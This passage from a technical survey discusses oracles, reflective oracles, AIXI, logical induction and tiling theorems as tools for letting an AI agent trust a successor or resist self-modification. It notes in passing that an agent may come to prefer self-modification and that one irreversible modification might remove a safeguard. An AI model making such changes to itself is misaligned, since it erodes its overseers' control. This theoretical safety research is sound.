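An agent that reasons in PA cannot prove this. But the principle is a Pi_1 sentence, because we can write it as "for all b, y and t, if y codes a proof of Safe(b) in PA, then p_b does not print 'bad' at step t". A program can search all triples (b, y, t) and halt if it finds a counterexample. The agent asks H_1 whether this program halts. PA is sound, so the answer is "no", and the agent can approve the successor after one question. Löb's theorem does not apply, because the agent learned the principle from its oracle instead of proving it in PA.

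The agent can ask the same question about a successor that uses a much stronger theory, such as ZF. For any r.e. theory that includes PA, the question amounts to whether the theory is consistent. A consistent theory has no false Pi_1 theorems. If the theory is inconsistent, it proves every action safe, so the search finds a counterexample if any action is unsafe. This means the successor can use a stronger theory than any the agent has studied, as long as an ordinary program can list its theorems.

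However, an agent with H_1 has little need for this successor's judgement, because it can use H_1 to determine whether each action b is safe by checking whether p_b ever prints "bad". The successor misses some safe actions. For example, suppose p_b searches for a contradiction in PA and prints "bad" only if it finds one. This action is safe, but PA cannot prove that it is. The agent may still want a successor to do work elsewhere.

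### The same oracle on both sides

Now give the successor H_1 as well, and let it act on proofs in T_1, which consists of PA and all true Pi_1 sentences. A program with H_1 can list these axioms. Even if each Safe(b) is still Pi_1, the principle

for every b, if T_1 proves Safe(b), then Safe(b)

is now Pi_2. A proof in T_1 may use an axiom t of the form "for all x, B(x)", and it counts only if t is true. So the principle says that for every b, every such proof and every step, *either there is* an x for which B(x) fails, or p_b does not print "bad" at that step. The formula that Chao and Seraji write out for Sigma_n-soundness gains a quantifier in the same way when n goes from 0 to 1.

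PA and finitely many answers from H_1 are not enough to prove this principle. If they were, T_1 would prove the principle. T_1 also proves that some particular action is unsafe, so it would then prove its own consistency, which it cannot do. An agent with H_2 can settle the principle with one question.

Instead of using proofs, the successor could query H_1 to find out whether p_b ever prints "bad". If p_b is an ordinary program, "every action the successor approves is safe" follows from the definition of H_1, so the agent can approve a successor with the same oracle. This works when nothing that happens after b depends on an oracle, for instance when the successor chooses one action and then shuts down. If the successor keeps consulting H_1, a program that simulates the future has to consult H_1 too. Safe(b) is then a claim about a program with access to H_1, which H_1 does not cover.

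A variant of the argument for the jump shows that no checker with oracle A can approve every safe program with oracle A unless it also approves an unsafe one. Let C be a checker with oracle A that never approves an unsafe program. Let D be a program that runs C on D itself and prints "bad" if C approves it. If C approved D, D would be unsafe, so C does not approve D. D therefore never prints "bad", and C fails to approve a safe program. A better checker with the same oracle would fail to approve a different safe program.

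### An oracle for all of arithmetic

Suppose the agent has a stronger oracle, one for TA, which answers every question in the language of arithmetic. It can then settle the safety of any successor that uses H_1, H_2 or any other H_n, because "p never prints 'bad'" is a Pi_{n+1} sentence when p uses H_n.

If the successor also has the oracle for TA, the agent has no general way to ask its own oracle whether the successor will ever print "bad", because no formula of arithmetic defines the set of programs with oracle TA that never print it. Suppose a formula did. For each sentence S, we can write a program that queries the oracle about S and prints "bad" if S is false. The formula would hold of this program exactly when S is true, so it would define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. An oracle for the jump of TA can decide whether any given program with oracle TA ever prints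 "bad", but it cannot decide this for all programs that use the jump itself as their oracle.

| Oracle the successor uses | The claim that it never prints "bad" | What settles this for all such successors |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pi_1 | H_1 |
| H_1 | Pi_2 | H_2 |
| H_n | Pi_{n+1} | H_{n+1} |
| TA | Not always expressible in arithmetic | The jump of TA |

For any oracle A, then:

- A program with the jump of A can decide, for every program with oracle A, whether it ever prints "bad".
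- No program with oracle A can do this.
- If T is a consistent theory of the kind described above, T does not prove "for every b, if T proves Safe(b), then Safe(b)", provided that T refutes Safe(b) for some b.

An agent may still find a special argument for trusting a particular agent with an equally strong oracle, just as we can prove without an oracle that some ordinary programs halt. But it has no general method for finding such arguments. Oracles allow general trust only in strictly weaker successors, which an agent can check directly.

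### Acting alongside a copy

An agent sometimes has to deal with a copy of itself without approving it. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* works out one such case, Newcomb's problem, for an agent that uses updateless decision theory (UDT). Such an agent chooses as if it were deciding what every copy of its program does. In Newcomb's problem, one box contains 1,000 dollars, and a second contains a million if a predictor expects the agent to take only the second box. The predictor runs the agent's program to make its prediction.

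Both the agent and the world it lives in may call the halting oracle, but the agent uses it only to ask whether a theory S, such as PA, proves a given sentence. These are questions about ordinary programs that search for proofs, so the oracle can answer them even though the sentences describe programs that use the oracle. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. If S proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action.
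2. Otherwise, find for each action a payoff that S proves would follow from it.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

S proves that taking one box yields a million and that taking both yields 1,000, because the two calls to the agent's program must give the same result. If S also proved a different payoff for one of these actions, it would prove that the agent does not take that action. By step 1 the agent would then take it, making that theorem false. So if S is sound, the agent takes one box and gets the million.

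The agent gets a good result here without predicting what it or its copy will do. The argument for this result assumes that S is sound, but S does not prove that step 2 finds only the right payoffs. An agent that reasoned only in S would therefore have the same difficulty approving this agent as any other successor that uses S.

### Why AIXI cannot model another AIXI

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a definition of an ideal learning agent with unlimited computing power. At each step it takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. It does not know its environment, so it considers every environment ν_1, ν_2, ν_3 and so on in a large class and forms the mixture

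ξ = w_1ν_1 + w_2ν_2 + w_3ν_3 + ...

where the weights w_i are positive and add up to at most 1. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward according to ξ. The class contains all *lower semicomputable* environments, which means that a program can compute better and better lower bounds for the probability of each sequence of percepts.

Leike and Hutter measured how far AIXI is from being computable. Under Hutter's original definition with an unlimited future, AIXI is not even limit-computable. One reason is that two actions may be equally good, and ties are hard to detect. Another is that the definition of value counts only futures in which the percepts never stop. If value is defined differently and actions need only be within a margin ε of the best, AIXI becomes limit-computable, so a program with H_1 can run it. An ordinary program still cannot, at least for some choices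 of the weights, because it could then solve the halting problem. If an agent knows which computable environment it is in, an ordinary program can find actions within ε of the best.

AIXI is therefore computationally stronger than its environments, much as an agent with H_1 is stronger than an ordinary successor. An environment that accepts a description of any history and replies with AIXI's next action is deterministic. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that a deterministic, lower semicomputable environment must be computable. Since AIXI is not computable, this environment is outside AIXI's class of environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) draws the same conclusion about any environment that contains another agent running AIXI. The theorems that guarantee good learning assume that the true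 environment is in the class, so they do not apply in these cases, though this does not prove that AIXI would do badly there.

A wider class would not help, for a reason similar to the argument about the checker. Suppose a program with oracle A could learn to predict every binary sequence that programs with oracle A can produce. Another program with oracle A could run this predictor and always output the digit to which the predictor gives the lower probability. The predictor would never give the next digit a probability above one half, so it would never learn this sequence. Learning to predict every sequence that programs with oracle A can produce therefore requires a stronger oracle than A.

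Wyeth and Hutter also study a variant that predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. It uses a universal mixture over whole histories of actions and percepts, but its actions come from a process outside that mixture. In an environment where each percept repeats the previous action, at least one uncomputable sequence of actions prevents the variant from ever reliably learning this rule. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the variant would ever choose such a sequence. A standard correction, which rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1, lets it learn every deterministic environment in the class, whatever actions it takes. Wyeth and Hutter prefer a version of AIXI with an oracle that can answer questions about the machines that use it.

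Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should be limit-computable, because otherwise no program can approximate it and it cannot guide practical research. The version of AIXI that accepts a margin ε meets this standard. A general method for approving agents of its kind does not, because it would have to answer questions about arbitrary programs that use H_1, which requires H_2. A computer can approximate H_1's answers by revising its guesses, but it cannot approximate H_2's answers this way.

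### A finite universe

The jump exists because programs can run forever and questions can range over infinitely many numbers. Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* proposes avoiding both. It cites a physical estimate that our universe can hold at most 10^120 bits of information. An agent in such a universe could assume limits on the length of histories, the number of actions and observations, and the precision of probabilities, which would leave only finitely many possible environments, histories and agent programs.

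"For every b, Safe(b)" becomes "Safe(b_1) and Safe(b_2) and ... and Safe(b_k)", and we can replace all other quantifiers the same way. This leaves propositional logic, in which a computer can settle every sentence by checking cases. The resulting theory is consistent, complete and decidable. Halting is decidable too, because a deterministic program with finite memory must either stop or return to an earlier state and loop forever. Hibbard suggests that agents could use this theory instead of PA to avoid the problems with Löb's theorem that *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* describes.

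The proposal is logically correct. Löb's proof needs a code for every sentence of the theory, and a theory about finitely many objects has too few objects to serve as codes. For this reason, the theory also cannot state its own soundness in the usual form. TA cannot do so either. An agent would approve a copy by checking every case, not by trusting its proofs.

There can be too many cases to list. A universe with 10^120 bits has 2^(10^120) possible states, so a sentence that lists them all would not fit in the universe. Even a program with 100 bits of memory can run for up to 2^100 steps before it repeats a state, and a computer that simulated a billion steps per second would need about 40 trillion years to follow it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the related point that an agent can hold an exact model of an environment smaller than itself, but not of one that contains it, because the model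 would have to include the whole agent.

A general proof saves time because one short argument by induction can cover any number of cases. An agent with limited time therefore has a reason to use a theory like PA even in a finite universe, but it then faces the Löbian obstacle again.

Hibbard considers inaccurate models, small memories and slow reasoning more serious problems for real agents than the incompleteness of PA. His agent records how well its past actions turned out, learns a model that includes its own computations, and uses the model to predict the value of each possible next action, including actions that change the agent. It does not try to prove anything about its successors. His example is chess, where the known relation between a program's search depth and its playing strength lets us predict how well an improved program will play before anyone builds it.

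This method assumes nothing about the form of the future agent, so it can apply to an equal or stronger one. But Yudkowsky studied proofs because a proof from true axioms adds no independent risk of disaster each time an agent modifies itself, and this method loses that advantage. He argued that statistical testing is unsuitable for changes that could cause a catastrophe, and an agent that predicts from its past record has no examples of catastrophe to learn from.

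## Do probabilities allow self-trust where proofs do not?

No ordinary oracle can predict every program that uses it, because a program can ask for a prediction of its own behavior and then do the opposite. An oracle that can answer at random can still be right about the probability of each outcome. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses this to define an oracle that answers questions about programs that call the same oracle.

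### An oracle that may answer at random

The programs can flip coins and call an oracle O, whose answers may also be random. A question to O is a pair (M, p), and it asks whether the program M returns 1 with probability greater than p. Suppose for now that M halts with probability 1 and returns 0 or 1. O is *reflective* if, for every such question:

- O always answers "yes" if M returns 1 with probability greater than p;
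- O always answers "no" if M returns 1 with probability less than p.

If the probability is exactly p, O may answer either way, with any odds. Since M can call O, the definition constrains all of O's answers together, and it is not obvious that any oracle satisfies it.

Let M be the program that asks O whether M returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then returns 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If O answers "yes" with probability r, then M returns 1 with probability 1 − r.

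- If r < 1/2, M returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2. O must then always answer "yes", which makes r = 1.
- If r > 1/2, M returns 1 with probability less than 1/2. O must then always answer "no", which makes r = 0.

Both cases are impossible, so r = 1/2. M returns 1 with probability 1/2, and O may answer at random because this is exactly the probability in the question.

Two agents that reason about each other have the same problem as M. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If each player could predict the other's definite choice, one of them would always want to change. Fallenstein and colleagues let each player make a single call to O. Player i has a program E_i that returns 1 with probability

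(1 + expected utility of action 1 − expected utility of action 0) / 2,

where utilities lie between 0 and 1. The player asks O whether E_i returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2 and takes action 1 if the answer is "yes". This always picks a best action, and the players end up in a Nash equilibrium, where neither gains by changing alone. In matching pennies, each chooses heads half of the time. For every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle makes the players play it. The oracle therefore also coordinates the players, and the result depends on all of them having the same one.

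### Why such an oracle exists

The existence proof describes an oracle by two lists of numbers. For each question, query(M, p) is the probability that O answers "yes". For each program, eval(M) is a claimed probability that M returns 1. We treat each state of a running program as a program in its own right. Given any pair of lists, we call another pair a *revision* of it if the new lists obey these rules:

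1. query′(M, p) is 1 if eval(M) > p, and 0 if eval(M) < p. It can be anything if eval(M) = p.
2. If M halts at once with output 1 or 0, eval′(M) is that output.
3. If M takes an ordinary step to a state N, eval′(M) = eval(N).
4. If M flips a coin, eval′(M) is the average of eval over the two resulting states, weighted by the odds of the coin.
5. If M asks O about (M′, p), eval′(M) is the average over the two resulting states, weighted by query(M′, p).

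A pair of lists that is a revision of itself describes a reflective oracle. Ky Fan's infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a pair exists if every pair has a non-empty, closed and convex set of revisions and the relation "is a revision of" is preserved under limits.

This last condition depends on the freedom in rule 1. Suppose the rule required the answer "no" when eval(M) = p. In a sequence of lists where eval(M) falls towards p from above, the oracle would answer "yes" every time but would have to answer "no" at the limit. M shows that an oracle required to give a definite answer at the boundary unavoidably fails there.

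The rules put few constraints on programs that run forever. Such a program moves from state to state without producing an output, and rule 3 requires only that all these states have the same value. In general, eval(M) lies between the probability that M returns 1 and the probability that M does not return 0. These probabilities are equal if M always halts. Otherwise, the choice of oracle determines how the remaining probability is divided between 0 and 1.

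### Computing one in the limit

The fixed-point theorem gives no method for finding the oracle. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, showed that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that a program can approximate their answers by revising its guesses. Their program numbers all the questions. At stage k, it assigns each of the first k questions a probability of "yes" that is a multiple of 2^(−k). It then runs the programs these questions are about for k steps and checks whether the values violate the definition of a reflective oracle. If it finds no violation, it refines the values at the next stage. If no refinement passes the check, it backtracks.

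The program has finitely many choices at each stage, so it returns to any given stage only finitely often. It never runs out of choices because a reflective oracle exists and its rounded values pass every check. The guesses therefore settle on a reflective oracle.

Reflective oracles therefore cannot decide which programs halt. Suppose some program could use any reflective oracle to decide this with better than even odds. Querying the oracle about that program with p = 1/2 would then give a definite and correct answer every time. With these answers, a program can compute the final values of a limit-computable oracle to within 1/3. Another program could then compute how the oracle answers a query about the program itself and deterministically do the opposite, which contradicts reflectivity.

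*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends the construction to programs with more than two outputs and uses a stricter definition. Leike and colleagues allow any mixture of answers when p lies in the gap left by non-halting, whereas Wyeth and colleagues require a single cutoff q for each program, with "yes" for every p below q and "no" for every p above it. A program can then find q to any precision by binary search.

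### What it can tell an agent about a successor

Suppose an agent has a reflective oracle and is considering an action b that would create a successor with the same oracle. Let M_b simulate what happens after b up to some deadline, returning 1 if a disaster occurs and 0 otherwise. If M_b always halts, the oracle determines the exact probability of disaster. A direct simulation can only sample outcomes, and it never finishes if the successor is simulating the agent at the same time. With the oracle, the agent and the successor can each make one call and finish.

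Without a deadline, the method is much weaker. Let M_b now return 1 if a disaster ever occurs and otherwise run forever. The cutoff q for M_b is at least the probability of disaster, so an agent that approves b only when q is tiny never underestimates the danger. But if b is perfectly safe, M_b never halts, and q can be any number from 0 to 1. As Wyeth and colleagues point out, for a program that never halts, we can choose the value in advance and some reflective oracle will agree with it. With some oracles, the cutoff for a harmless action is therefore 1.

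The consistency of PA is also a claim that a search for a contradiction never ends, so a reflective oracle need not give a useful answer about it. The oracle predicts what programs return, including programs that consult it, but it does not settle general claims like the instances of uniform reflection.

### A predictor that belongs to its own class

AIXI's class of environments leaves out those that contain another AIXI. Reflective oracles remove this limitation, but stronger ordinary oracles do not, because the jump that makes the best predictor's forecasts computable also enlarges the class it has to cover, as Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*.

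Programs with access to a reflective oracle O generate a class of probability distributions over sequences, once O has reassigned the probability lost to non-halting. This class contains a predictor ξ that *dominates* it: for each distribution ν in the class, ξ gives every finite sequence at least w times the probability that ν gives it. The weight w is positive and depends on the length of the shortest description of ν. The total logarithmic loss of ξ therefore exceeds that of ν by at most a fixed amount, however long the sequence.

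Kusum uses this to show that the forecasts of ξ are well calibrated on every infinite sequence. Suppose that ξ forecasts a 1 with probability close to 0.7 infinitely often, but a 1 appears on only 60 percent of those occasions. A hypothesis that copies the forecasts of ξ, but lowers them slightly whenever they are close to 0.7, would then outperform ξ by an amount that grows without limit. But a program with O can compute this hypothesis from the forecasts of ξ, so it belongs to the class and ξ dominates it. This is a contradiction, so no such sequence exists. The argument fails for an ordinary mixture because hypotheses built from the mixture's forecasts may fall outside its class. We prove the calibration of ξ from outside, and the proof does not imply that ξ assigns a high probability to its own calibration.

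In 2016, Leike and colleagues applied the same idea to agents that act. For every environment in the class, some optimal way of acting is computable with O. The agent compares the values of two actions by asking O a single question. If the values are equal, O may answer either way and the agent still acts optimally. Such an agent can give positive probability to environments that contain other agents of equal power. Game theorists call this a grain of truth, and before reflective oracles they knew how to achieve it only for small classes of strategies. Wyeth and colleagues write that the 2016 paper did not fully solve the problem as Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed it in 1993, and they give a corrected solution.

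*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* constructs a related object, a "reflective universal inductor", for agents that model a whole universe that includes them. The inductor must be consistent with universes in which agents consult it, and the paper proves that such inductors exist.

A grain of truth does not guarantee good behaviour. Leike and colleagues describe two agents that play matching pennies forever without knowing the game. The first repeats heads, heads, tails and wins two thirds of the rounds, while the second always plays heads and wins one third. The second could win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads, but it never tries because it initially believes that any deviation would probably leave it with no reward ever again. Each agent's class of hypotheses includes the other agent, and each acts optimally by its own beliefs, yet they never reach an equilibrium.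 Agents explore enough to avoid this if they choose a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and act on it. If all players do so, the probability that each is playing an almost optimal response tends to 1.

### A probability for every sentence

A reflective oracle assigns probabilities to the outputs of programs. *Definability of truth in probabilistic logic* (Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz, 2013) instead assigns a probability to every sentence of a language that can also describe those probabilities.

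Let P give each sentence a probability. P is *coherent* if it gives probability 1 to every logical truth and 0 to every contradiction, and if P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B) for all A and B. Suppose that P also gives probability 1 to the axioms of PA, with enough theory of real numbers to discuss probabilities. We add to the language a symbol Pr, meant to stand for P itself. The *reflection principle* states that for every sentence A and all rational numbers a and b:

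if a < P(A) < b, then P("a < Pr(⌜A⌝) < b") = 1.

P thus assigns probability 1 to correct statements of its own probabilities to any finite precision. Tarski's theorem rules out an exact definition of truth within a language, but the open interval avoids this obstacle because it does not require exact values. The liar sentence in Tarski's argument has two probabilistic versions.

Let H be a sentence equivalent to "Pr(⌜H⌝) < 1/2". If P(H) were below 1/2, P would assign probability 1 to that fact, and so to H. If P(H) were above 1/2, P would assign probability 1 to that fact, and so probability 0 to H. Both cases are contradictory, so P(H) = 1/2, just as a reflective oracle gives each answer about the contrary program with probability 1/2.

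Let G be equivalent to "Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1". If P(G) were below 1, P would assign probability 1 to "Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1", and so to G, which is a contradiction. So P(G) = 1, and P assigns probability 1 to "Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1", which is false of P's actual value. But P also assigns probability 1 to Pr(⌜G⌝) exceeding 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, so the error is smaller than any positive rational number. If the principle also covered closed intervals, P would assign probability 1 to "Pr(⌜G⌝) ≥ 1" too, and would be incoherent.

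The existence proof uses the same fixed-point theorem. Given P, we consider every coherent P′ that assigns probability 1 to the axioms of PA and to each sentence "a < Pr(⌜A⌝) < b" that is true of P. At least one such P′ exists, because we can interpret Pr as P and give each sentence probability 1 if it is true under that interpretation and 0 if it is false. The relation between P and P′ is preserved under limits because the intervals are open, so a sequence that converges to a number between a and b eventually stays between them. A fixed point is a P that satisfies the reflection principle.

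This proof gives no algorithm, and no program can compute a coherent P that is certain of PA. If one could, a program q could use it to answer "yes" about every theorem of PA and "no" about every sentence that PA refutes, by checking whether the estimated probability is above or below 1/2. Let S be equivalent to "q answers 'no' about S". If q answers "no", PA can prove S by verifying q's computation, so q should have answered "yes". If q answers "yes", PA can refute S the same way, so q should have answered "no". But a limit-computable P does exist. Any violation of the conditions shows up at some finite precision, so a search with backtracking, like the one for reflective oracles, converges to a suitable P.

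### Each case but not all cases

Under the reflection principle, P can give probability 1 to every instance of a "for all" sentence and probability 0 to the sentence itself. In the example of G, P gives probability 1 to "Pr(⌜G⌝) > 1 − 1/n" for each n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. If Pr(⌜G⌝) exceeded 1 − 1/n for every n, it would be at least 1, but P gives probability 1 to "Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1". So P gives probability 0 to "for every n, Pr(⌜G⌝) > 1 − 1/n".

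McGee's theorem shows the same pattern for truth predicates. A probabilistic counterpart of the omega-rule would require P("for all n, A(n)") to be the limit of P("A(0) and ... and A(n)") as n grows. No coherent P satisfies both this requirement and the reflection principle. An agent with reflective beliefs could therefore be certain that somebody will press a button one day while being certain, for each particular day, that nobody will press it on that day, as in the procrastination paradox.

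P cannot be certain of the reflection principle itself either, if it is also certain that Pr gives equivalent sentences equal probabilities. P is certain that Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1. If it were also certain of the reflection principle, it would be certain that Pr gives probability 1 to the sentence "Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1". That sentence is equivalent to G, so P would be certain that Pr(⌜G⌝) = 1, a contradiction. P is certain of arbitrarily tight bounds on each of its own probabilities, but it cannot consistently be certain of the general statement that it always is.

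### Beliefs that improve with time

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, in *Logical Induction* (2016), replaced the single distribution with a sequence of beliefs that a program can compute. Demski and colleagues explain the idea through betting. The traditional argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who violates them will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose. That argument assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. A logical inductor only has to avoid losing bets that are easy to find.

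The construction is a market in sentences. On day n, a program posts prices between 0 and 1 for finitely many sentences. A share in A is worth 1 if A is true and 0 if false. A second program lists the theorems of PA. Traders are polynomial-time programs that decide each day how much to buy or sell, depending on the prices. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay bounded while its possible gains grow without limit, where "possible" means compatible with the theorems listed so far. The market is a logical inductor if no trader exploits it.

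A program can produce such prices by combining more and more traders, limiting what each can lose, and finding prices at which the combined trader has almost nothing to gain. This is another fixed point, but it involves only finitely many sentences each day, so the program can approximate it. The price of each sentence converges, because otherwise a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high. The limiting prices form a coherent distribution that gives probability 1 to every theorem of PA, so no program can compute them. Each day n has its own sentence, "the price of this sentence on day n is below 1/2", and its price on day n tends to 1/2 as n grows.

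### What a logical inductor trusts

Let f be a computable function that picks a later day f(n) > n, within certain limits on how long it takes to compute. Let A_1, A_2, A_3 and so on be sentences that a polynomial-time program lists, and let p_n be a probability for each day. The *self-trust theorem* says roughly that on day n,

the probability of A_n, given that its price on day f(n) will exceed p_n, is at least p_n,

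up to an error that tends to 0. The exact statement replaces "will exceed p_n" with a quantity that rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the future price passes p_n. Kusum uses the same device for the ranges in the calibration theorem. A sharp cutoff would let a sentence refer to the cutoff and do the opposite, as the program M does at 1/2.

The theorem lets the inductor rely on an opinion it has not yet formed. Conditional on further thought raising its confidence in A_n above 0.9, it is already about 90 percent confident in A_n. This is close to the trust an agent needs to have in a successor that thinks for longer.

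If every A_n is 0 = 1, the theorem implies that the inductor becomes confident that its price for 0 = 1 on day f(n) will not exceed 1/2. This does not conflict with Gödel's theorem, because the claim concerns a finite computation, and PA can prove it by carrying out that computation. The inductor becomes confident earlier, and if f grows very fast, it trusts its day-f(n) prices long before it could calculate them.

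A similar result holds for consistency. Let Con_m be the sentence "no proof of 0 = 1 in PA has m or fewer symbols". For any computable f, however fast it grows, the day-n price of Con_{f(n)} tends to 1. PA proves each of these sentences, though the shortest proof may be enormous. If the price were below 0.99 infinitely often, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait until PA proves the sentence and collect the profit, exploiting the market. If ZF is consistent, the same argument gives growing confidence that ZF has no contradiction of length f(n) or less.

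The price of Con(PA) converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose it tended to 1, so that the price of ¬Con(PA) tended to 0. A trader could buy one share of ¬Con(PA) when its price falls below 1/2, another when it falls below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on. The trader would spend less than 1 in total, while the number of shares it held would grow without bound. PA never refutes ¬Con(PA), so it would never rule out that every share pays 1, and the trader would exploit the market. The same argument with Con(PA) in place of ¬Con(PA) shows that the price of Con(PA) does not tend to 0.

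The inductor's probability that PA is consistent up to any given computable bound approaches 1, but its probability for Con(PA) stays below 1 in the limit. Adding Con(PA) to the axioms would bring that probability to 1, but the probability of Con(PA + Con(PA)) would still be below 1 in the limit.

These guarantees concern the long run. The theorem does not give a day by which the error will be small, and on early days the prices can be almost anything. Errors that tend to 0 can still have an infinite sum, as 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... does, so the theorem does not remove the accumulated risk that led Yudkowsky to study proofs.

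### Agents that do not want to change themselves

Demski and colleagues define trust by preference instead of belief. An agent trusts another agent, or its later self, if it would not prefer to modify it when given the chance. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning, but he did not prove that any particular agent keeps its design. Demski and colleagues give four theorems showing that particular agents do, which they present as sketches.

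In their model, a policy assigns an action to each observation the agent might make. Some actions are self-modifying, meaning they force the agent to take certain actions at other observations. Each self-modifying action has an ordinary twin that looks the same from outside. For example, a robot might rewire itself with a soldering iron or only pretend to.

The first theorem concerns an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once. The theorem assumes *fairness*, meaning that expected utility depends on what the agent does and not on how it came to do it. Every self-modifying policy then has an equally good ordinary policy with the same outward behaviour, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent plans everything in advance and never has to trust a decision it cannot predict.

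Their other theorems concern an agent that chooses each action separately, when it makes the relevant observation. Such an agent may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, without remembering the first choice, and gets 10 dollars for green twice, 5 for red twice and nothing otherwise. If it believes it probably pressed red the first time, it presses red again. It would then have a reason to modify itself. The second theorem assumes that no such coordination failure exists, an assumption Demski and colleagues call unjustifiable.

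The third theorem does involve reasoning about later choices. Suppose that at observation o the agent considers a self-modifying action m, which would force it to take action c at another observation o′. The theorem assumes that m changes the agent's response only at o′ and that c is not self-modifying. The argument compares m with ordinary actions in five steps.

1. By a detailed version of fairness, m is exactly as good as its ordinary twin would be if the agent were going to take c at o′ anyway.
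2. That is no better than the best combination of an ordinary action at o and any action at o′.
3. The agent expects to do at least as well if the action at o′ is "whatever belongs to the best combination", even though it may not know which action this is. Demski and colleagues call this *Faith in Joint Argmax*.
4. The agent is certain that the action it would choose at o′ on its own belongs to the best combination.
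5. The agent is certain that it follows its own decision rule, so "I will choose as my rule says" adds no information. What remains is the value of the best ordinary action at o.

So m is no better than the best ordinary action. The agent concludes this without knowing what it will do at o′, as a realistic account of trust requires.

Most of the trust comes from step 3. Like uniform reflection for an agent that relies on proofs, it connects "my later self will choose this" with "this is good". Demski and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong, and compare it to knowing exactly how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They prefer the third theorem to the fourth, a variant with different coordination and foresight assumptions.

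Steps 3 to 5 also use expectations about the agent's own expectations. The framework of Christiano and colleagues could make these consistent, but not feasible to compute. Demski and colleagues would like to use logical induction instead, and they describe two obstacles. First, an updateless agent does what is best according to its initial beliefs, and a logical inductor's initial beliefs are close to arbitrary. Second, such an agent has to consider every belief state it might reach, and a sentence that describes all the probabilities in a belief state is too long to be assigned a probability in that state. They report a proposal by Sam Eisenstat for extending the probabilities to such sentences and conjecture that further conditions would lead to a tiling theorem.

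### Without perfect foresight

*Tiling Without Omniscience* tries to weaken the assumption in step 3. It first allows the agent's estimate in that step to be too low by at most ε. No other step amplifies this error, so the agent prefers self-modification by at most ε. The question is then whether the agent can learn to make the error small.

The paper considers an agent that faces the same decision repeatedly and learns from the rewards it receives. It argues that the agent's average error over the first T rounds tends to 0 as T grows. Steps 4 and 5 introduce further errors, which depend on the probability the agent assigns to having misidentified the best action. The paper argues that the average of these errors also tends to 0 if the agent's estimates track its actual rewards.

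Step 4 still needs an assumption about the problem. The agent's action at o must give no information about its action at o′, and one ordinary action at o must be best whatever happens at o′. The paper offers two ways to avoid this:

- It can restrict the result to situations where the action the agent actually takes at o is at least as good as every ordinary alternative, whatever it does at o′. The agent may then miss the best overall policy.
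- The agent can commit to trying every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, though more and more rarely. Rewards must then have stable averages, and the decision must recur, so this does not help with a choice that the agent makes only once.

Both conclusions are weaker than that of the original theorem. Even if the average tends to 0, the agent can strictly prefer to modify itself in infinitely many rounds, provided that those rounds become rare enough, and a single irreversible modification might remove a safeguard. The second method also requires the agent to repeat every ordinary combination, including any that would be catastrophic.

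The proof still relies on the fairness assumption and the limit to one changed response, and it also requires the agent and its modified version to share one set of prices. If a successor ran a separate inductor to form its own beliefs, the argument would need a way to compare the two sets of prices. *Tiling Without Omniscience* leaves how to do this as an open problem.
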